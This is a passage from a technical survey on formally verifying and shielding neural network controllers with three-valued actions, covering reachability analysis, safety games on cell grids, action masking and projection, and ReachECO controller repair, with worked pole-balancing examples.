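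VerticalCAS, with its nine advisories, is the only one of the 12 benchmarks that has a finite list of outputs. CORA and JuliaReach do not support this benchmark directly and needed custom programs. CROWN-Reach checked at each step that only one advisory was possible. The tools took less than half a second on each case, compared with Julian and Kochenderfer's 175 processor-hours, but the task was much smaller because the starting altitudes spanned only four feet and the tools used one fixed rule for the pilot's acceleration.

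The tools found violations in several cases. These do not contradict the earlier proof, because the benchmark requires vertical separation during ten seconds when the aircraft are still far apart horizontally.

Some continuous problems remain hard to verify. No tool verified the full starting region of a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task closely related to the one on which Hamilton and colleagues tested three thrust levels. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety rule, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the target. The rule is hard to check because speed and distance are both nonlinear functions of the state variables.

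None of these studies used the same tool to analyse the same plant with both three outputs and a continuous one, so they cannot be used to measure how much time a three-valued action set saves. However, they show that a continuous output no longer rules out a proof, even with 12 state variables.

### Boundaries, branches and dimensions

Three outputs help most in cells with only one possible action. In the mountain car, decision boundaries crossed very few cells, but a controller that must approximate a partial input by switching between outputs always operates near a boundary. Near its target, several actions may be possible in almost every cell it visits. A wide dead zone helps because the controller coasts inside it. Some designers avoid boundaries inside cells by defining the controller on the cells from the start.

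If the analysis keeps a separate box for every sequence of actions, it can have up to 3^k boxes after k steps. Marking cells on a grid instead prevents this growth, because boxes that overlap the same cell share one mark. There can't be more marks than cells, but each mark covers the whole cell, including parts that no box reached.

Bacci's experiments measure this trade-off. On the three-action pendulum, merging each new polyhedron into an older one that contained it reduced the number of polyhedra from 5,436 to 1,494 without changing the bound on the failure probability, 0.057. On a two-action cruise control task with rectangles, merging cut the running time from 176 to 85 minutes but raised the bound from 0.040 to 0.084.

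The number of possible actions in each cell grows exponentially with the number of control inputs. If a network has separate outputs for each control input, as in a Decoupled Q-Network, the verifier can check the inputs one at a time. A quadruped with 12 motors then needs 36 queries per cell instead of 531,441. But if five motors each have two possible levels in a cell, the analysis must still follow 32 combinations, some of which may never occur.

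The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does in the grids for computing safe sets. The mountain car's grid averages about 584 divisions for each of its two variables. The same resolution for six variables would give 4 × 10¹⁶ cells, which one processor would take about 270,000 years to check at ReluVal's speed on the mountain car. An analysis that starts from a small region only has to check the cells it reaches. Polyhedra can save far more work. The successful proofs for the six-variable cruise control task with exact sensors needed an average of 610 polyhedra.

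### Between two decisions

A plant can fail between two decisions even if it is safe at both. Suppose the double integrator is at x = 9.99 with velocity 0.2, there is a wall at x = 10, and the controller applies full reverse for 0.5 seconds. In the model, the body would be at 9.965 and moving away from the wall at the next decision, but it would have hit the wall before then, because its path reaches 10.01 after 0.2 seconds.

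The proofs by Julian and Kochenderfer and by Bacci and colleagues use models that advance one control step at a time, so they do not cover the motion between steps. For the double integrator, the analysis can account for this motion by moving the wall closer by h²/8, which is about 0.03 for a half-second step. This is the most that the position can exceed the larger of its two endpoint values while the controller holds one input.

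Most plants have no such simple formula. Tools such as Flow* and CORA instead compute a set that contains the plant's motion throughout an interval of time, and LinCon uses Flow*. Three-valued inputs make this computation easier because, once the verifier has listed the possible actions in a cell, the tool has at most three differential equations to follow, each with a known constant input.

Shorter control steps leave less time for unseen motion, but they can make a cell-based proof harder. Suppose the cells are 0.2 wide in velocity. Full braking for 0.2 seconds moves every velocity in the 0.4–0.6 cell into the 0.2–0.4 cell. Full braking for 0.01 seconds gives velocities from 0.39 to 0.59, which overlap both cells, so the original cell stays marked. After 100 such steps, the real body has lost 1 unit of velocity, but according to the analysis its velocity may still be unchanged. Much narrower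 cells would solve this but would require many more queries.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) measured a similar effect with continuous steering. A network steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, and the analysis has to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. The analysis uses 16,384 cells and a second network that generates the images.

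| Decisions per second | Share of the state space proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |

More frequent decisions normally improve control, so the decline comes from errors that build up with each step of the analysis. Sasaki and colleagues suspect the same cause in their cart-pole benchmark, where the controller decides every 0.02 seconds. CORA was the only tool that verified the benchmark, and only with the starting region shrunk to 40% of its width in each dimension.

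Bacci and colleagues found a slight effect in the other direction. They proved four of six cart-pole controllers safe with a step of 0.001 seconds, and three of the six with a step of 0.02 seconds. This may be because their polyhedra do not have to fill whole cells of a fixed grid, but six controllers are too few to be sure.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues also analysed steering that reacts continuously, with no control step. They replaced the network in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin, and obtained a safe share of 84%. This is not yet a full proof, because for about 80% of the cells, existing verifiers could neither confirm nor refute that the network stays within the margin, even with up to 12 hours per query.

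## Shields, restricted action sets and repair

A reachability proof checks the actions of a finished controller. A designer can also work out which actions are safe in each cell before training a controller. With one three-valued input, that means checking three actions per cell.

### A game on cells

The first step is to build a finite abstraction of the plant, a graph with one node per cell. For each action, arrows lead from a cell to every cell the plant might occupy one control step later. An action often has several arrows from the same cell, because states in that cell can end up in different cells.

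The graph defines a game. The controller picks an action, and an imaginary opponent picks which of that action's arrows to follow. The controller wins if the plant never fails. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, note that the safe set is the set of states from which the controller can win such a safety game. On the graph, a program finds the winning cells as follows:

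1. Block every action that has an arrow to failure.
2. Remove every cell in which all actions are blocked.
3. Block every action that has an arrow to a removed cell, and return to step 2 until nothing changes.

Suppose the tilt x of a pole grows by half in each control step unless the controller pushes it back:

x(k+1) = 1.5·x(k) + u(k)

The pole fails if its tilt reaches 3 on either side. The table shows the six cells with a positive tilt, each 0.5 wide, and the range of tilts after one step. The six cells with a negative tilt are mirror images.

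| Cell | After −1 | After 0 | After 1 | Actions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to −0.25 | 0 to 0.75 | 1 to 1.75 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75 to 1.5 | 1.75 to 2.5 | −1, 0 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.25 | 1.5 to 2.25 | 2.5 to 3.25 | −1 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.25 to 2 | 2.25 to 3 | 3.25 to 4 | −1 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 2 to 2.75 | 3 to 3.75 | 4 to 4.75 | none |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2.75 to 3.5 | 3.75 to 4.5 | 4.75 to 5.5 | none |

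The program first removes the outermost cell, because even a full push back can leave the tilt above 3. It then removes the cell from 2 to 2.5, because its only remaining action can lead to the outermost cell. The program keeps the cell from 1.5 to 2, because a full push back holds the tilt below 2. Eight of the twelve cells remain, covering tilts from −2 to 2.

In this example, the result matches the true safe set. At a tilt of 2, a full push cancels the growth, and beyond 2 the tilt grows whatever the controller does. In general, the method loses some safe states near the boundary because it removes whole cells.

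The last column of the table is a shield. At each control step, the controller looks up its cell and may use only the actions listed there. The shield for all twelve cells needs 36 bits of memory, one for each pair of cell and action. It blocks an action only if the opponent could then force a failure, so it leaves the controller as much freedom as the graph allows.

### Q-learning on the cells

A program can also learn Q-values on the same graph. The usual way to discretise a plant for Q-learning is to simulate only the centre of each cell, but Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *How to discretize continuous state-action spaces in Q-learning*, point out that other states in the cell may move to different cells. For example, under a full push back, the centre of the pole's cell from 2 to 2.5 moves from 2.25 to 2.375, so in a centre-only model the pole stays in that cell for ever. The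 real pole leaves the cell on the next step and eventually falls.

Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud instead draw arrows to every cell that the plant might reach. To find these cells, they simulate the centre and add a margin on all sides:

L_s·η + L_u·μ

Here η is the width of a state cell and μ is the width of an input interval. L_s and L_u measure how strongly the next state depends on the current state and the input, respectively. If the controller uses only the exact inputs −1, 0 and 1, μ is zero and the second term disappears.

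The program keeps two Q-tables, one pessimistic and one optimistic. The pessimistic table satisfies

Q_min(s, a) = r_min(s, a) + γ · min over s′ of [max over a′ of Q_min(s′, a′)]

where s′ runs over the cells to which action a might lead, and r_min is the lowest reward in the cell. As in the safety game, the controller chooses the action and the opponent chooses the next cell. The optimistic table uses the highest reward and the most favourable next cell, so the true Q-value lies between the two.

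Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud tested the method on a mountain car with three inputs and 160 divisions for each of position and velocity. The policies from both tables reached the goal. The table shows the largest gap between the two Q-tables for different grids, with a discount of 0.5:

| Inputs | 40 divisions | 80 divisions | 160 divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| 6 | 1.99 | 1.83 | 1.14 |
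| 12 | 1.98 | 1.18 | 0.86 |

With a reward of −1 per step and this discount, every Q-value lies between −2 and 0, so a gap of 2 means the bounds don't narrow this range for at least one state and action. Finer grids generally reduce the gap, but it remains large even with the finest.

The paper also derives a formula for how fast the gap must shrink, but the derivation uses a false lemma. According to the lemma, the difference between two inputs is at most a constant times the distance between the states where the controller applies them. Two neighbouring states with opposite inputs violate this. The proof that the true value lies between the two tables does not use the lemma.

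In a second test, the controller used inputs −1, 0 and 1 to bring an oscillator to the origin. The simulation stopped on arrival, so it does not show whether the controller could have held the oscillator there.

### Masking, replacing and projecting

A designer can apply the list of safe actions before or after the controller chooses. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three methods. Masking removes unsafe actions before the choice. Replacement substitutes a safe action if the controller chooses an unsafe one, and the substitute can be random or come from a fail-safe controller. Projection substitutes the safe action closest to the one the controller chose.

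For the pole at a tilt of 0.7, the shield allows −1 and 0. Suppose an unprotected policy chooses −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The methods change these probabilities as follows:

| Method | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Masking | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Random replacement | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Fail-safe replacement (always −1) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
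| Projection | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the safe actions, so it changes the policy's action distribution least. Projection shifts probability towards actions at the edge of the safe set, so the controller explores them more than other safe actions.

Masking suits finite sets best. A program can check each of the three actions, delete the unsafe ones and choose the remaining action with the largest Q-value. In DQN training, the maximum in the target must also run over safe actions only. With continuous inputs, the program would have to describe the whole range of safe actions at every step. Krasowski and colleagues proposed the first method for this, which maps the controller's output into a box of safe actions. The box must have the same centre as the full range, so it can exclude many safe actions, and no such box exists if only −1 is safe, as for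 the pole at a tilt of 1.7.

Projection needs a measure of distance between actions. It works well for continuous inputs on control-affine plants, where finding the nearest safe action can be a standard quadratic optimisation problem. With three levels on one input, comparing distances is enough. Replacement needs neither a finite action set nor a distance. With a fail-safe controller, it checks only the proposed action, so it is the easiest method to extend to plants with many inputs.

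Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, two with finite action sets and three with continuous ones, and trained each ten times. All methods used the same precomputed safe set. None of the protected controllers violated the safety limits, while unprotected ones still did after training converged. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened much less often than projection.

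Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the protection intervened improved both replacement and projection. With the penalty, their average reward exceeded that of the unprotected controllers.

These averages mix finite and continuous action sets, so they cannot be used to rank the methods for three-valued control. The restrictive box may also have reduced the performance of masking in the three continuous algorithms. Krasowski and colleagues cite one driving study in which agents using masking over three actions reached the goal less often than agents using continuous projection, and they suggest the coarse action set as a possible cause.

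### Actions that are safe in every state

For the pole, none of the three raw inputs is safe in every cell. At a tilt of 1.7 only −1 is safe, and at −1.7 only 1 is. The shield therefore has to check the state at every step.

Each action can instead be a feedback rule, which computes the input from the state. Three such rules for the pole are u = −0.6x, u = −0.8x and u = −x, which multiply the tilt by 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 respectively. From any tilt between −1 and 1, all three stay within the actuator limit and bring the pole closer to upright, so a learning program can switch between them in any order without letting the pole fall. However, the rules require intermediate inputs, so they do not suit a thruster that is either on or off.

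In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to a simulated quadcopter. A DQN chooses among 81 feedback controllers every 0.1 seconds. All of them share one Lyapunov function, a measure of the tracking error that every controller reduces whenever it reaches the edge of the permitted region:

V(z) = zᵀPz

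The vector z contains the errors in position, velocity and other quantities, and P is a fixed matrix. Since the same V works for all 81 controllers, the state stays inside the region {V ≤ ρ} no matter what order the DQN uses them in. The designer chooses ρ small enough that every error in the region is acceptable.

Switching between controllers can be unsafe even if each is stable on its own, because each may have a different V, and a switch that does not increase one V can increase another. An earlier version, *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* by Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), proves stability with a separate V for each controller, which does not justify its claim that any sequence is safe. Even random choices stayed safe in all 40 of its test flights, but this is weaker evidence than a proof.

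In the later paper, 700 simulated flights started at up to 90% of the permitted V, and some switched controllers at random. None left the region. In ordinary flights, the average hovering error was 10.9 millimetres with the DQN and 13.3 millimetres with a fixed controller from the same set.

Tsai and colleagues also trained a DQN on a second set of controllers, each stable on its own, for which they found no shared V. Under ideal conditions, this DQN was as safe as the one trained on the certified set. With a sensor delay of 60 milliseconds, it stayed safe in 2% of flights, compared with 100% for the certified set. However, the proof does not cover delays, and the difference may be due to the more aggressive controllers in the second set. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no controller was safe.

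### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

A shield intervenes while the machine is running, whereas ReachECO, the repair method of Kresse and colleagues, changes the controller beforehand, and only where a safety proof fails.

It works on controllers that assign one action to each cell. Kresse and colleagues use networks of small lookup tables, which they train by gradient descent and then convert exactly into a digital circuit. The proof therefore does not have to approximate a neural network. The repair proceeds as follows:

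1. Compute the reachable set one control step at a time, including the motion between decisions, until some part of it could fail.
2. Look for another action there that avoids the failure.
3. If there is none, go back one control step and look for a plan that is safe for two steps, then for three, and so on. The plan needs a safe action for every cell the plant might enter.
4. Collect the plans from all failures. A constraint solver then picks one action per cell that satisfies all of them, with a preference for actions close to the original ones. If the plans conflict, go back further.
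5. Resume the proof from the first step that the changes affect.

The search has to go back from a failure because a plant can leave the safe set several steps before it fails. During the search, the program also records losing states, from which every permitted action leads to failure, so it solves the safety game only around the failures, not on the whole grid.

The finished repair is a small extra circuit that detects the repaired cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's output there. Everywhere else the correction is zero, so the controller behaves exactly as before. The circuit runs in parallel with the controller and adds no delay.

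Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns is safe from the whole starting region, for a chosen number of steps or forever. They also prove that the procedure always stops, with a repaired controller or the answer "unknown". If the search tries every action and the solver does not time out, the procedure finds a repair whenever some controller on the same cells would pass the same checks. A safe controller may still exist when the answer is "unknown", because the computed reachable sets are larger than the true ones.

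| Task | State variables | Actions tried for repair | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2 | Full braking only | 153 on average | 19 s |
| Docking | 4 | One per state, from a backup controller | 0, 5 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 min |
| Car | 4 | 8 steering options | 39 | 42 s |

In cruise control, the five original controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe at all future times from starting distances of up to 100 metres. With the exact losing states supplied in advance, repair took 2 seconds and raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861. Retraining the same controllers with this information also led to a proof, but it took 25 seconds and changed the output in 97% of states, compared with 8% for ReachECO.

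In the cruise control experiments, a shorter list of actions also made repair faster. For starting distances of up to 30 metres, repair took 29 seconds with 11 braking and acceleration levels, and 5 seconds with full braking alone. At 100 metres, some plans had to cover 11 or more steps, and the search with 11 levels became infeasible because there are about 285 billion possible sequences of 11 actions. Three levels would allow 177,147, but Kresse and colleagues did not try this. Full braking was enough because it is the safest input in this task.

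In the docking task, the speed limit rises with the distance to the target. According to Kresse and colleagues, no entry in a 2025 verification competition could verify the task's full starting region. ReachECO started from a larger region and proved that three controllers stayed safe until they docked. These controllers were easier to analyse than ordinary networks, so the result does not show that ReachECO's reachability analysis is stronger. Before repair, one controller was safe in only 76% of simulated runs. The repair changed 3,309 of about 689 million cells. Another controller needed no repair, although it failed in 4.4% of runs that started outside the region the proof covers.

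The car's controller had completed 1,000 simulated runs without a failure, but the proof failed at the third control step. ReachECO's repair changed 39 of 40,000 cells. The simulated car almost never visited some of the changed cells, so the repair may have removed either a rare danger or only a false alarm from an overly conservative analysis.

None of the three tasks used exactly three levels for repair. They support using a short list of actions, and a single well-chosen action was enough in cruise control and docking.

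### Too many cells, too few actions and wrong models

With 100 divisions per state variable, six variables give 10¹² cells, and a shield with three actions needs 375 gigabytes. ReachECO analyses only the cells that the controller reaches, so it avoids storing most of the grid. Even so, Kresse and colleagues tested at most four state variables and name higher dimensions as the main challenge. Fail-safe replacement needs no grid if a program can verify the proposed action while the machine is running.

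Larger cells save memory but can cause the program to remove every cell. If the pole's range is divided into three cells, each 2 wide, every action in the two outer cells can lead to failure. Every action in the middle cell can then lead to an outer one, so the program removes all three cells, although every tilt between −2 and 2 is safe. Extra input levels would not help, because any input spreads the middle cell over a range 3 wide, which is too wide to fit within that cell.

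In other cases the action set is too coarse, as in the narrow corridor. Suppose the pole must stay within 0.4 of upright. A full push from any permitted tilt overshoots to the other side, and zero input lets the tilt grow, so with three levels only a perfectly upright pole is safe, however small the cells are. A controller with continuous inputs can apply u = −1.5x, which brings the pole upright in one step from any permitted tilt. A designer who finds no safe action should therefore try smaller cells first, and then extra levels or a shorter control step.

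Every guarantee also depends on the plant model. Suppose the tilt grows by a factor of 1.6 per step instead of the model's 1.5. The shield treats a tilt of 1.9 as safe, but even with a full push back at every step, the tilt passes 2 after one step and 3 after four. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a model that covers everything the real plant might do, including disturbances.

A designer can meet this requirement by drawing more arrows. If the growth factor may be anywhere between 1.5 and 1.6, a full push from the cell between 1.5 and 2 can leave a tilt of up to 2.2. The program then removes this cell too, and the shield keeps the pole between −1.5 and 1.5. The true limit for the worst growth factor is 1.67, so the shield excludes a little of the safe set, but its guarantee covers the whole range of factors.
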